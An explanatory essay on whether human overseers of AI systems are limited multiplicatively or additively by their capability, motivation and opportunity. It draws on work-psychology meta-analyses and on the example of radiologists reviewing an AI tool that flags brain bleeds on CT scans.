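# Human capability and motivation as limits on effective oversight of AI systems

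## What are capability, motivation and oversight, and how might the first two combine?

Human oversight of AI means having people watch an AI system at work and step in when it errs. The European Union's AI Act requires it for high-risk systems, and many people regard it as the last safeguard when technical measures fail. Oversight can also fail, and one way to think about why comes from an old formula in work psychology, in which a person's performance is their ability multiplied by their motivation. If the formula applies to overseers, an expert who does not bother to check is almost useless, and so is a diligent novice who cannot tell a good output from a bad one. A rival view is that ability and motivation add together, so more of one makes up for less of the other.

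*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) describes a hospital setting in which an AI tool searches CT scans of the head for bleeding, marks suspect regions and gives each scan a probability of haemorrhage. A radiologist then reviews the result. Suppose the tool gives a low probability to a scan that shows a small bleed, and the radiologist approves the finding. This is an escaped error, meaning an AI error that the human reviewer doesn't correct. She may have studied the image closely and failed to make out the bleed. Or she may have glanced at the low score and moved on, though she would easily have seen the bleed if she had looked. The signed report looks the same either way, but training in reading scans would help much more in the first case than in the second.

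### Capability, motivation, effort and opportunity

Capability is what a person can do on a given task at full effort. Psychologists call this "ability" and have mostly measured cognitive ability. Van Iddekinge, Aguinis and colleagues (2018), in *A Meta-Analysis of the Interactive, Additive, and Relative Effects of Cognitive Ability*, define it as the capacity to process, understand and learn information. They explain that it affects performance mainly through job knowledge, because quick learners come to know more about their work. Cognitive ability is therefore a rough proxy for capability in oversight. A radiologist finds small bleeds because she has read many scans, and a newcomer with a high score on a reasoning test cannot yet do the same.

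Motivation is what sets the direction, intensity and persistence of a person's effort. It can't be observed directly. It can be a lasting trait, as in people who work hard at most things, or a state specific to one task at one moment. Effort is the time and attention the person spends, which is the visible result of motivation. Researchers easily confuse the two. Van Iddekinge and colleagues note that measures of state motivation typically assess the time, effort or attention that someone devotes to a task. For an overseer, the simplest measure of effort is the inspection rate, the share of AI outputs that she examines before approving or rejecting them. A low inspection rate does not prove low motivation, since she may have had only an hour to review three hundred scans.

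People explain each other's successes and failures with much the same pair of ideas. Weiner and Kukla (1970), in *An attributional analysis of achievement motivation*, describe the psychologist Fritz Heider's 1958 analysis of everyday explanations. Heider's term "power" covers ability and intelligence, and determines whether a person can reach a goal. His other term was "trying", and neither covers the three hundred scans.

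Opportunity is the time, information, tools and authority that a situation gives a person, whatever their capability and motivation. Blumberg and Pringle (1982), in *The Missing Opportunity in Organizational Research*, complained that existing theory predicted individual performance weakly and inconsistently, and blamed the neglect of the opportunity to perform. They proposed a three-dimensional model in which opportunity interacts with capability and motivation. Pringle and Blumberg (1986), in *What Really Determines Job Performance?*, suggested that when promising employees do not live up to their potential, the cause may be their workplace, for example a lack of role models or of challenging work. Researchers on personnel management later used the three factors as the ability-motivation-opportunity (AMO) model.

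Opportunity should be treated separately from capability and motivation because a lack of it can look like a lack of either one. A radiologist with ten seconds for each scan will miss bleeds that she would find in two minutes, which makes her look less capable than she is. She will also leave some images unopened, which makes her look careless. Anyone who scores her work without recording how much time she had and what the screen showed her will blame her for the hospital's failings.

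### What an overseer does

Gaube and colleagues, twenty researchers from computer science, psychology, law and neighbouring fields, define human oversight as a deliberate activity meant to sufficiently reduce the risks of using an AI system for a particular task. One or more people monitor the system's operation and output, and they intervene when professional judgment, established criteria or the law call for it. "Deliberate" means that an organisation has to designate these people, train them and give them a place in its structure, so someone who happens to notice an error is not an overseer. Oversight is effective to the extent that it lowers the likelihood and severity of harm. By this measure, a radiologist who reads every scan with great care but never catches an error that matters has not provided effective oversight.

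Oversight runs in a loop. The overseer monitors the system, assesses whether anything she detects poses a risk, decides what to do, and intervenes or lets the output stand. Her intervention changes the situation, and she goes on monitoring. In the hospital, she notices that the tool has missed a bleed, judges that the omission endangers the patient, decides to override the tool, and rewrites the report. Some oversight is slower. A clinical safety officer may track the tool's accuracy over weeks and have the developers retrain it if the accuracy drifts.

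Gaube and colleagues treat monitoring as a signal detection task, in which the overseer gathers cues until she has enough evidence to act. Signal detection theory describes her by her sensitivity (d′), which is how well she tells faulty outputs from sound ones, and her response criterion (c), which is how much evidence she needs before she flags an output. To monitor successfully, she must have the relevant cues available, notice them, and interpret them correctly. Whether the cues are available depends on opportunity. Noticing them depends on both capability and motivation, since gaps in training, attention or motivation can all impair it. Interpreting them depends largely on knowledge, but also on the downsides she expects from an error or an intervention.

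The same authors use the term "oversight capability" for the step from seeing a problem to acting on it. The term is much broader than capability as defined above, because it covers the authority to act, the skill to intervene, the willingness to do so, an understanding of the situation and coordination with colleagues. A hospital that found its radiologists short of "oversight capability" would still not know whether to train them, motivate them or give them permission to override the tool.

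An overseer also differs from an operator, who uses or runs the AI system to do a task. One person can hold both roles. The radiologist who reads scans with the tool's help is an operator, and she acts as an overseer when she overrides its findings and reports a pattern of errors. A senior colleague who audits the diagnoses afterwards only oversees. Other people operate a system without overseeing it, such as the patients using a mental health chatbot whom Langer, Dachselt and colleagues mention in *Challenges of Human Oversight*, the report of a 2025 research seminar at Schloss Dagstuhl in Germany.

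### Four conditions for effective oversight

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, define oversight more narrowly than Gaube's group does, leaving out the monitoring of system performance and engineering decisions. Both groups see the main purpose of oversight as mitigating risk. From that purpose, Sterz's group derives four conditions a person must meet for her oversight to work.

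Causal power is the power to make a relevant difference to the system or its effects. A working stop button provides it, but a broken one does not, nor does a right to object in an organisation that ignores objections by default. Epistemic access means knowing enough about what the system is doing, what could go wrong, and what each possible intervention would bring about. Self-control means that the person can decide on any course of action open to her and follow through. The paper's example of someone who lacks it is a person watching over a fleet of autonomous vehicles, a job so uneventful that a normal person's mind cannot help wandering. Severe lack of sleep has a similar effect. Having fitting intentions means that she wants to mitigate the risks, with due regard for the other interests at stake. People who will not make the effort lack such intentions, as does a racist who oversees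 a university admission system and overrides it whenever it ranks people of colour highly.

On this account, an overseer is effective if and only if she has causal power, epistemic access, self-control and fitting intentions. The first three together make her morally responsible for the outcome, so Sterz and colleagues summarise effectiveness as moral responsibility plus fitting intentions. An overseer who had the power, knowledge and self-control to correct an error, but did not care to, is fully to blame for it. Sterz and colleagues deliberately do not list competence as a separate condition. A competent person knows what to do and is able to do it, so competence already contributes to the other conditions, above all epistemic access and self-control.

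The conditions map onto capability, motivation and opportunity only roughly.

| Condition | Belongs chiefly to | Where the match is imperfect |
|---|---|---|
| Causal power | Opportunity | Some interventions take skill, so training and expertise can add to it |
| Epistemic access | Capability and opportunity | It also takes motivation, because a person who does not look does not know |
| Self-control | Capability and motivation | Exhaustion and dull work undermine it, and employers have a hand in both |
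| Fitting intentions | Motivation | Training can teach what the role demands, and conflicting duties can pull intentions away from it |

Epistemic access is the condition that makes capability and motivation hardest to separate. The radiologist who studied the scan but could not make out the bleed lacked it, and so did the radiologist who never opened the image. An investigator who found only that epistemic access was missing would therefore not know which explanation of the missed bleed was true. Sterz and colleagues acknowledge this overlap by listing motivation as a help to epistemic access, self-control and fitting intentions.

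Self-control is also hard to place because a lapse in attention can reflect limited capability or weak motivation, and the two look alike from the outside. If nobody could stay alert through a four-hour shift of watching vehicles, even with full effort, the failure is a limit of capability. If the overseer could have stayed alert but let her attention go, she lacked persistence, which is part of motivation. The boundaries between the conditions are not firm either. The authors' summary of their work for the Dagstuhl seminar, included in the report by Langer and colleagues, lists three conditions, with "control and power" as a single item.

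A single score for how motivated overseers are does not show whether they have fitting intentions. The racist in the admissions office may work very hard, but his effort is directed at the wrong goal. Milder cases are probably more common. Sterz and colleagues describe a manager who has to invite only the best candidates to interview and also has to guard against unfairness in the hiring system. When the only remedy for unfairness is to invite people who look less suitable, these duties conflict, and her intentions may no longer fit the role of overseer, however much she wants to do her job well.

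### The formula and its rival

According to Latham's textbook *Work Motivation*, the equation "job performance = ability × motivation" goes back to Maier's *Psychology in industry* (1955). At the time, psychologists working on selection and placement dealt with ability, social psychologists studying relations inside organisations dealt with motivation, and few of them used both to predict performance. Maier's former student Victor Vroom made the claim explicit in 1964 in his expectancy theory, which explains motivation by what people expect their efforts to bring them. He wrote that "the effects of ability and motivation on performance are not additive but interactive".

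People who make no effort all achieve very little, so differences in ability can show only once they try. Lyman Porter and Edward Lawler called the idea "empirically, logically, and psychologically convincing" in 1968, and other theorists built it into goal-setting theory and general models of job performance. Yates, Jagacinski and Taubman (1979) described it as generally assumed but only partially demonstrated. Direct tests remained few, and when Van Iddekinge and colleagues pooled the available data, they found that the effects of ability and motivation mostly add rather than multiply.

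To compare the models, put capability *C* and motivation *M* on scales from 0 to 1, where 0 means none at all. In the additive model performance *P* is a weighted sum:

$$P = w_C C + w_M M, \qquad w_C + w_M = 1$$

With equal weights this is the average of the two scores. In the multiplicative model performance is their product:

$$P = C \times M$$

Now take an expert who hardly cares and an overseer who is middling on both counts.

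| Overseer | Capability | Motivation | Average | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indifferent expert | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.09 |
| Middling on both | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |

They perform equally well under the additive model, but under the multiplicative model the middling overseer does almost three times as well as the expert. The averages and the products are on different scales, so only comparisons within a column are meaningful. Psychologists call the additive model compensatory, because strength in one factor offsets weakness in the other, and the multiplicative model noncompensatory.

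A researcher with real data can fit both models in one regression:

$$P = b_0 + b_1 C + b_2 M + b_3 (C \times M)$$

The interaction is the part of performance that the product of capability and motivation explains beyond what the two explain separately. If *b*₃ is zero, the additive model holds. In the pure multiplicative model, only the *b*₃ term remains. Many models lie between these two, so a positive interaction alone is limited evidence for the pure multiplicative model. It can mean that motivation helps able people somewhat more, without implying that performance fails entirely when motivation is absent.

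The "if and only if" of Sterz and colleagues fits neither equation. It makes each of their conditions necessary, meaning that a given level of performance requires a minimum level of each factor, however high the others are. Suppose adequate oversight takes at least 0.4 of both capability and motivation. The middling overseer then passes and the indifferent expert fails, as one would expect from the multiplicative model. But someone with 0.4 and 0.4 also passes, with a product of only 0.16, while someone with 0.9 and 0.3 fails despite a higher product of 0.27. Sterz and colleagues add that effectiveness comes in degrees and that the threshold depends on the context.

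Opportunity can enter as a third multiplier. An able and willing overseer, with 0.9 on both scales, who has hardly any time (0.1) then scores 0.081. The indifferent expert with all the time needed scores 0.09, so an employer who saw only the results could not tell the two apart. It is doubtful, though, that a three-way product is the right form. Singh (1986), in *Life Performance = Motivation x Ability x Opportunity*, had 72 people predict performance from information about the three factors and found no evidence that they multiplied the factors. They used as many as 11 different models. His experiment concerned how people judge performance, which may differ from how performance comes about. Cerasoli's *Performance = ability x motivation*, which used students' official records, gives a hint about performance itself. The strength of the interaction between capability and motivation varied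 with the presence of resources critical to the task, though not always as he had predicted.

An employer hiring overseers has more choice if the additive model is true. Van Iddekinge and colleagues point out that the employer may then be able to hire applicants who are high on one factor and more moderate on the other, whereas the multiplicative model may require a high level of both and so shrink the pool. Suppose the hospital wants a performance of at least 0.6. If performance is the average of capability and motivation, a flawless reader of scans, with a capability of 1, qualifies with a motivation of 0.2. If performance is the product, she needs a motivation of 0.6, and anyone who scores below 0.6 on either factor cannot qualify.

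The two models also differ on the effect of training. Under the additive model with equal weights, a course that raises capability by 0.1 raises performance by 0.05, whoever takes it. Under the multiplicative model, the middling overseer still gains 0.05, but the indifferent expert gains only 0.01. Raising her motivation from 0.1 to 0.2 instead would double her performance to 0.18. Latham makes the general point in *Work Motivation*: an organisation wastes its spending on training to the extent that employees choose not to learn, or not to apply what they have learned.

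Incentives likewise achieve little when people lack ability. *Ability as a Moderator of the Relationship Between Job Attitudes* (1966), an early application of the formula published in *Personnel Psychology*, used questionnaires from 211 middle and lower managers. It predicted that managers low in ability would perform about the same whether or not they felt their pay depended on performance. By the same reasoning, paying a bonus to a radiologist who cannot recognise a small bleed will make her inspect scans for longer but find hardly any more bleeds.

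## Do studies of work show that capability and motivation multiply?

A hospital choosing between spending on training and spending on bonuses needs to know whether capability and motivation multiply, but for decades individual studies gave conflicting answers. Some found that ability mattered more among motivated people, others found no interaction, and a few found that ability mattered less as motivation rose. In *Ability-personality interactions when predicting job performance* (1998), Sackett and colleagues searched four data sets, including the US Army's Project A, for interactions between ability and personality traits that stood in for motivation. They found these interactions no more often than would be expected by chance.

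A single study is weak evidence on whether capability and motivation multiply, because interactions are usually small and take large samples to detect. Pooling many studies would help, but nobody had the data to do it until 2018.

### What the pooled data showed

Van Iddekinge and colleagues found 57 studies, out of more than 3,000, that appeared to meet their criteria. The main criterion was that the researchers had measured ability, motivation and performance in the same people. None of the 57 reported how the product of ability and motivation correlated with the other variables, which is necessary to test for an interaction. So the team wrote to the original researchers, and 33 of them sent raw data or ran the analysis themselves. This yielded 40 samples with 8,507 people for testing the interaction, and 55 samples with 11,283 people for simpler questions.

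All the studies used objective tests of cognitive ability. The team accepted measures of motivation as either a trait or a state. They left out studies whose designers had deliberately widened the range of scores, for example by comparing only very able people with very weak ones, and this exclusion matters for the dispute that followed.

Ability and motivation were almost unrelated, with a correlation of .07. Both correlated with better performance (.44 for ability, .29 for motivation). These figures are corrected for unreliable measures and for samples with a narrower range of people than the population, as happens when an employer has already turned away the weakest applicants. Together, ability and motivation predicted performance with a multiple correlation of .56, where 1 is perfect prediction. Adding their product raised it to .58. Ability accounted for 60.1% of the variance in performance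 that the full equation explained, motivation for 30.5%, and their product for 9.4%.

The multiplicative model also implies that an extra unit of ability should improve performance more in people who are more motivated. It did, but only slightly. Each standard deviation of ability was associated with a gain in performance of .22 standard deviations among people one standard deviation below average in motivation, .24 among those at the average, and .25 among those one standard deviation above it.

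Results varied widely around these averages. The team compared the slopes at high and low motivation in 67 analyses. In 34% of them, the slope was at least .10 higher at high motivation, as the multiplicative model predicts. In 40% the two slopes differed by less than .10, and in 25% the slope was at least .10 lower at high motivation.

| Samples | Ability | Motivation | Interaction | Slope at low, middle and high motivation |
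|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 60.1% | 30.5% | 9.4% | .22, .24, .25 |
| Job performance | 36.1% | 46.9% | 17.0% | .12, .14, .15 |
| Training performance | 76.5% | 13.2% | 10.3% | .22, .24, .26 |
| Laboratory tasks | 69.0% | 28.7% | 2.3% | .34, .34, .34 |
| Motivation as a trait | 61.0% | 27.1% | 11.9% | .17, .18, .19 |
| Motivation as a state | 66.9% | 29.3% | 3.7% | .31, .31, .32 |

The percentages are shares of the explained variance. The interaction was weakest in the laboratory, although Van Iddekinge and colleagues had expected it to be strongest there because researchers can measure more precisely and can raise or lower motivation. The interaction was also weaker for state motivation than for trait motivation, even though state motivation predicted performance better (.37 against .23).

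Motivation mattered far more on the job than in training. With the interaction left out, ability and motivation contributed equally to job performance, whereas ability contributed 83% in training and 71% in the laboratory. Almost anyone can concentrate for an hour in front of an experimenter, but job performance measures tend to reflect what people typically do over long periods. Van Iddekinge and colleagues warn that training and laboratory studies may therefore overestimate the importance of ability on the job. An experiment in which volunteers check AI output for an afternoon could do the same.

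The 9.4% is probably too high. Adding any variable to a regression, even a column of random numbers, raises the explained variance a little by chance. In a sample of 100 people, the gain is about 1% of the total variance. If ability and motivation explain only a tenth of the total, that 1% is about a tenth of the explained variance. This would explain why the interaction looked larger in small samples and where ability predicted performance poorly. Van Iddekinge and colleagues instead attribute the small-sample pattern to a few people with extreme scores dominating the results.

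The interaction also had more weight in published studies (12.2%) than in unpublished ones (2.0%). A preference for positive results could produce such a gap. Replication Index's *Magical Moderated-Multiple Regression* (2020), a blog post on research methods, discusses 343 articles from six management and applied psychology journals. Their p-values cluster just below .05, the usual limit for statistical significance, which suggests that some researchers test several interactions and report the one that is significant. But most studies in the meta-analysis were not about the multiplicative model, so the researchers had little reason to look for this interaction. The published studies were also more often field studies, where the interaction looked larger. When Van Iddekinge and colleagues took such features into account together, publication status made no significant difference.

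The conference paper *Honey, Who Shrunk the Standard Errors in my Moderated Multiple Regression?* (2026) addresses a related puzzle. Tests of interactions have low statistical power, yet surveys of the literature find that they often succeed. The paper examines whether omitted squared terms explain this. A squared term allows the benefit of a factor to level off. If it is left out and two factors correlate, their product can reflect a curve in the effect of just one of them. This is unlikely to be a serious problem for ability and motivation, which hardly correlate.

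### The objection and the reply

Vancouver, Carlson and colleagues (2021), in *Interpreting Moderated Multiple Regression*, argued that the method could not support the conclusion. They asked readers to imagine two actors with a barbell: the famously strong Dwayne "the Rock" Johnson, and Jim Parsons, who played the physicist Sheldon Cooper. If both would rather go on playing video games, neither lifts the barbell, but an additive model would still predict that Johnson performs better because he is stronger. If both are paralysed, neither lifts it, however much he wants to. Vancouver and colleagues found it hard to imagine ability or motivation affecting performance independently of the other.

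They then turned to how regression divides explained variance among predictors. Van Iddekinge's team had entered ability and motivation into the equation first and then measured how much more variance their product explained. But the product overlaps heavily with the two factors, and entering them first assigns all the shared variance to them. The variance the product adds is therefore a poor measure of how far the two factors work jointly.

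To illustrate this, Vancouver and colleagues simulated 1,000 people whose performance was exactly the product of two factors. In a regression on the simulated data, the separate effects of the factors accounted for 98% of the variance in performance, although the simulation contained no separate effects. Vancouver and colleagues suspected that the meta-analysis's figure of 9.4% for the joint effect was a similar underestimate, and that the joint effect might account for all of the explained variance.

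They also argued that the additive model was not the simpler theory, because a sum needs two weights and an intercept while a product needs only one scaling constant. They advised fitting the whole equation in one step and testing only whether the coefficient of the product, *b*₃, differs significantly from zero. If it does, researchers should not claim that the factors also have separate effects, and if it doesn't, they can drop the product.

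The original team, Van Iddekinge, Aguinis and colleagues, replied the same year in *Assessing and Interpreting Interaction Effects*. They accepted that the multiplicative model would hold for the two actors but said that no real organisation employs such people, because nobody hires a person with zero physical ability for physically demanding work, and employees with zero motivation tend to quit or get fired. They also disagreed about simplicity, because in an additive model ability has the same effect whatever a person's motivation. They then tested 69 data sets in the way Vancouver and colleagues had recommended. The coefficient *b*₃ was significant in 7 of them (10%), and in two of those the interaction ran in the wrong direction.

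Van Iddekinge and colleagues' answer to the simulation is less convincing. They say it should have used a pure interaction, which they define as what is left of the product after removing everything the two factors predict separately. When they reran it that way, the regression did assign all the variance to the interaction. But the remainder makes no sense as a theory of performance. Because two negatives multiply to a positive, it predicts that a person well below average in both ability and motivation will perform as well as a person well above average in both. The researchers themselves call this pattern unrealistic and take it as a reason to doubt that ability and motivation purely multiply. Maier's formula doesn't have this problem, because its factors are measured from zero rather than from the average.

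Much of the disagreement arises because psychological tests don't have a true zero. Someone who gets every question wrong on a reasoning test still has some ability. If a researcher adds 10 points to everyone's score, the coefficients of the separate factors change, but *b*₃ stays the same. A regression can therefore detect some multiplication, but it can't show whether the separate effects would vanish on a scale with a true zero. Both sides cite a 1979 article by Arnold and Evans on this point but draw opposite conclusions from it.

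### Why a true product can look like a sum

A little algebra shows how Vancouver's group could be right about the two actors while Van Iddekinge's team was right about ordinary employees. Suppose performance is exactly capability times motivation, and that the two are independent, with the same mean μ and the same standard deviation σ. Write each person's scores as the mean plus a deviation, so that *C* = μ + *c* and *M* = μ + *m*. Then

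$$P = C \times M = \mu^2 + \mu c + \mu m + cm$$

The terms μ*c* and μ*m* are what a regression reports as the separate effects of capability and motivation. Only the last term, *cm*, counts as interaction. Because the deviations are independent, the variances simply add:

$$\mathrm{Var}(P) = \mu^2\sigma^2 + \mu^2\sigma^2 + \sigma^4$$

With a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 1, this comes to 25 + 25 + 1 = 51. The interaction therefore carries 1/51 of the variance, or 2%, even though nothing but multiplication produced the scores. With a mean of 1 the sum is 1 + 1 + 1, and the interaction carries a third. What counts is how many standard deviations the average person stands above zero:

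| Mean, in standard deviations above zero | Share of variance due to the interaction |
|---|---|
| 1 | 33% |
| 2 | 11% |
| 3 | 5% |
| 5 | 2% |
| 10 | 0.5% |

(A bell curve with a mean and standard deviation of 1 would put one person in six below zero, which is meaningless for capability. But the result doesn't depend on the bell curve. It also holds for lopsided distributions in which many people are just above zero.)

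The reason is that an additive equation can closely match a product over the range where people score, even though it fails badly outside that range. With a mean of 5 again, someone with 4 on both factors has a product of 16, someone with 4 and 6 has 24, and someone with 6 on both has 36. The best additive equation predicts 15, 25 and 35, so it is never off by more than one point. But an expert with a capability of 8 and no motivation has a product of 0, and the equation gives her 15, the same as the person with 4 on both.

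Vancouver's simulation used a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.1, so the average person in it was also five standard deviations above zero. When Van Iddekinge and colleagues replicated it, the interaction explained 2% of the variance, which matches the algebraic result.

This also limits what can be concluded from the significance tests. In the primary studies, the additive model explained about 10% of the variance in performance. If performance were an exact product with a mean five standard deviations above zero, the interaction would add about 0.2 percentage points to that. A sample of 215 people, the average in these studies, has only about a 10% chance of detecting so small an effect. An 80% chance would require about 3,500 people. Van Iddekinge and colleagues checked their statistical power, but only for interactions that add 5 or 10 percentage points, which they considered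 the least that would be useful in practice. A true product would therefore have given roughly 7 significant results out of 69, which is what they found, while chance alone would have given 3 or 4.

One sample, of 9,396 people in military pilot training, was large enough, and it showed no significant interaction. That favours the additive model, though the correlations in this sample differed notably from those in the others. Van Iddekinge and colleagues also ran a single regression on the pooled correlations, which chance affects much less than it affects results from small samples. Adding the interaction raised the explained variance from .202 to .204. The increase is about 1% of the explained variance, compared with the 2% that an exact product would give.

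The slopes are more informative. If performance is exactly capability times motivation, the benefit of an extra unit of capability equals the person's motivation. If motivation has a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 1, that benefit is 4 for people one standard deviation below the mean and 6 for people one standard deviation above it, or 50% more. Given the observed slope of .24 at average motivation, a product would give slopes of .19, .24 and .29 at low, average and high motivation. The meta-analysis found .22, .24 and .25. But in the 22 samples from civilian organisations, the slopes were .15, .19 and .22, close to the .15, .19 and .23 that a product would give. I would be wary of this match because there were many subgroups to choose from and the interval around the .15 slope runs from .05 to .24.

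The reversed interactions are harder to reconcile with a product. In a sample of about 220 people, the difference between the slopes at high and low motivation has a standard error of roughly .14. If there were no interaction, the slope would be at least .10 steeper at high motivation in about 23% of such samples by chance, and at least .10 shallower in another 23%. Under the exact product, about half would show the rise and only about 7% the fall. The observed figures of 34% and 25% are closer to the additive pattern, especially since results from smaller samples vary more. Poor measures of motivation could still explain these figures if the product were correct. If people with high motivation scores were not trying much harder, the two slopes would be more similar and more samples would show a reversal by chance. Van Iddekinge and colleagues concede that very little research has measured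 effort directly, particularly in real workplaces.

For employees in the ordinary range, the additive model predicts performance about as well as more complicated models. But there is hardly any evidence for it among people with almost no capability or motivation. Such people are rare among employees, and the meta-analysis excluded studies that deliberately sampled extremes. Van Iddekinge and colleagues excluded them because comparing only extreme groups exaggerates the size of an interaction in the general workforce, but the exclusion also means that their data can't be used as evidence against the thought experiment.

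### When diligence makes up for low ability

Some of the reversed interactions may be more than chance. Harris-Watson, Kung and colleagues proposed in *The Interaction between Conscientiousness and General Mental Ability* that conscientiousness helps most where ability is low. Conscientiousness is a personality trait that covers organisation, planning, persistence, a sense of duty and the drive to achieve. A less able person needs another way to acquire the job knowledge that quick learners pick up easily, or a way to manage without it. Industrious people push themselves to learn what doesn't come easily, and orderly people can follow a procedure correctly without fully understanding the reasons for it. A mediocre reader of scans who uses a checklist to examine every region of the image might find a bleed that a gifted colleague would have seen at once.

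The team tested the idea on four samples of employees, with 300, 261, 1,413 and 948 people. In three of the four, conscientiousness made up for low to moderate ability. Among the most able employees, high conscientiousness was unimportant for performance of the core tasks or was even associated with worse performance. This pattern corresponds to a negative *b*₃ in the regression equation, the opposite of what Vroom and Maier would predict. It also differs from the additive model, in which conscientiousness offsets low ability but improves everyone's performance by the same amount.

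This result does not directly contradict the meta-analysis, which excluded general measures of conscientiousness because the trait is much broader than motivation. Harris-Watson and colleagues argue that earlier researchers missed the effect because they used narrow stand-ins for motivation, mixed the core tasks of a job with other kinds of performance, and assumed that each extra bit of conscientiousness brings the same benefit. These points are reasonable, but the effect appears only with a particular trait, outcome and curve, so it needs replication by other researchers, and one of the four samples did not show it.

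If the finding holds for overseers, employers should look for diligent people especially when the available staff are not very skilled. The multiplicative model implies the opposite, because it makes diligence most valuable in experts.

### Looking for bottlenecks

Dul (2016), in *Necessary Condition Analysis (NCA)*, proposed a method for finding necessary conditions using the edge of the data, rather than the average trend that regression fits through the middle. His example is the entrance test for an American graduate school, where no letter of recommendation can make up for a score that is too low.

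To apply the method to motivation, a researcher plots each person's motivation on the horizontal axis and their performance on the vertical axis. If good performance requires motivation, the upper left corner of the plot will be empty, because nobody with little motivation will perform well. The researcher draws a "ceiling line" between the empty corner and the rest of the plot, then uses it to find the least motivation that goes with each level of performance.

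Dul suggests that a product may express necessity better than a sum, since a single zero makes the whole product zero. But an empty upper left corner in a plot of performance against motivation would not by itself refute the additive model, because both models predict one. Suppose capability and motivation are measured on scales from 0 to 1. If performance is their product, it can never exceed motivation, so the ceiling rises from 0 to 1 as motivation increases. If performance is their average, a person with no motivation can still reach 0.5, so the ceiling rises from 0.5 to 1. The product model therefore leaves more of the corner empty. To tell the models apart, a researcher would have to observe people with very little motivation, whom ordinary samples lack.

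The method can still find things that regression overlooks, so Dul recommends using it alongside regression. Suppose one radiologist in fifty has no permission to override the AI tool. Across the department, permission explains very little of the difference in performance, so a regression would give it a small weight. But neither training nor a bonus will help that radiologist until someone grants permission.

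Hauff, Guerci and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring Necessary Conditions in HRM Research*, brought the method to personnel management. They observed that researchers in this field often believe a practice is necessary but test only whether it improves results on average, as though other practices could replace it. They illustrated the alternative with data on employee performance and on practices that enhance ability, motivation and opportunity. Because these practices are things employers do, such as running a training course or paying a bonus, the analysis concerns what a firm must offer its staff and bears only indirectly on how much capability or motivation a person needs.

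Van Rhee and Dul (2018), in *Filling the Black-Box of HR*, state a stricter version, in which ability, motivation and opportunity are each necessary and together sufficient. An employer should then spend money only on the factor that an employee lacks, because performance will not improve until that factor does. This amounts to saying that performance equals the lowest of the three scores:

$$P = \min(C, M, O)$$

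Under this rule a training course does nothing at all for the indifferent expert, because motivation is her lowest score.

Research on the ability-motivation-opportunity model has not settled which rule is right. *AMO Research in HRM*, a review of 74 quantitative articles, notes that it remains unclear how the three factors need to combine to produce performance. *Examining the Ability, Motivation and Opportunity (AMO) framework in HRM research*, by Bos-Nehles, Townsend and colleagues, says researchers are also unclear about how to define and measure the factors.

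Van Iddekinge and colleagues advise employers to set a minimum for applicants' total ability and motivation score, rather than a separate minimum for each. They also advise offering incentives to employees of all ability levels, not just the most able. Both recommendations are sensible for people in the range that the 40 samples covered. But a minimum total would also admit a very able applicant who won't check anything, and the additive model has not been tested on such people. How much this matters for oversight depends on whether watching an AI system brings people's effort close to zero, even if they would work hard at something else.

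## Does the multiplicative formula fit the checking of AI output?

The multiplicative formula is more likely to fit the checking of AI output than most of the jobs in the pooled studies. An overseer who never looks at a faulty output won't correct it, however skilled she is, whereas an unmotivated shop assistant still sells something because some customers walk in ready to buy.

Take one faulty output, such as an AI finding that misses a small bleed. The radiologist corrects it only if she inspects the scan, detects the bleed, and then acts by overriding the tool. The chance of a correction is

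$$P = i \times d \times a$$

where *i* is the inspection rate, *d* is the chance that she detects the fault if she inspects the output, and *a* is the chance that she acts if she has detected it.

This is a model, not a finding. The multiplication itself is just how probabilities combine when each step requires the one before it. What could be wrong is the link to Maier's formula, which holds only if motivation mainly sets *i* and capability mainly sets *d*. (Opportunity has a large say in *a*, since a radiologist without permission to override the tool can't act on what she sees.)

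Passi and Singh (2026) describe a similar chain in *The Oversight Fallacy*, a study of a computational biology laboratory that tests AI agents, which are systems that plan and carry out tasks on their own. In their view, users can intervene meaningfully only if they know the system's limits, can observe what it does, and can control it. For example, a pause button doesn't help someone who can't tell when to press it. If each component is necessary, the multiplicative formula and the "lowest score" rule fit equally well.

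Suppose the radiologist inspects 90% of outputs, detects 80% of the faults she inspects, and acts on 95% of those she detects. She corrects 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.95 = 0.68 of the faulty outputs. If she inspects only 20%, the figure falls to 0.15. Now suppose a course raises her detection rate from 0.8 to 0.9:

| Inspection rate | Corrected before the course | Corrected after the course | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
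| 0.9 | 0.684 | 0.770 | 0.086 |
| 0.2 | 0.152 | 0.171 | 0.019 |

Out of 1,000 faulty outputs, the course helps the radiologist catch 86 more if she usually inspects them and 19 more if she usually doesn't. Without any training, the reluctant radiologist would catch 76 more if she inspected 30% of outputs instead of 20%. No course could raise her detection rate above 20% while she inspects only 20% of outputs.

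### Where the premises are weak

Effort affects how well people inspect, as well as whether they inspect at all. A radiologist can open every scan but spend only two seconds on each. If low motivation halves both the share of scans she opens and her chance of seeing a bleed in those she opens, her correction rate falls by three quarters, from 0.68 to 0.17. Low motivation therefore does more damage than the simple formula implies.

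Skill also affects how often people inspect, which is a bigger problem for the formula. Someone who reads scans quickly spends less time on each one and may inspect more of them. Suppose the course raises detection from 0.8 to 0.9 as before, but also makes reading so much easier that the reluctant radiologist inspects 40% of outputs instead of 20%. Her correction rate rises from 0.15 to 0.34, a gain of 0.19. A diligent colleague, whose inspection rate can only rise from 90% to 95%, goes from 0.68 to 0.81, a gain of 0.13. The reluctant radiologist gains more, the reverse of what Maier's formula predicts, although the three probabilities still multiply exactly.

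Skilled people may also be better at choosing what to inspect. In the formula, *i* is the chance that a reviewer inspects a *faulty* output, which equals her overall inspection rate only if her choices are unrelated to where the faults are. An expert who opens one scan in five, but picks the difficult ones, might open most of the scans that the tool got wrong.

The multiplicative pattern can be hard to see in data on many people, for the reason given in the last section. Suppose a hospital's radiologists all have inspection and detection rates between 0.7 and 0.9. Leaving action aside, someone low on both corrects 0.49 of the faults, someone high on only one corrects 0.63, and someone high on both corrects 0.81. If the two effects simply added, the last figure would be 0.77. If the hospital scored each radiologist on ten errors planted in their work, luck would typically shift the score by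 about 0.15, far more than the 0.04 difference between the two models' predictions.

The choice of score matters too. If 2% of the tool's outputs are faulty, a radiologist who approves everything unread is right 98% of the time. A radiologist who corrects 68% of the faulty outputs and never overrides a sound one is right 99.4% of the time. A hospital that measured overall accuracy would conclude that inspection hardly matters.

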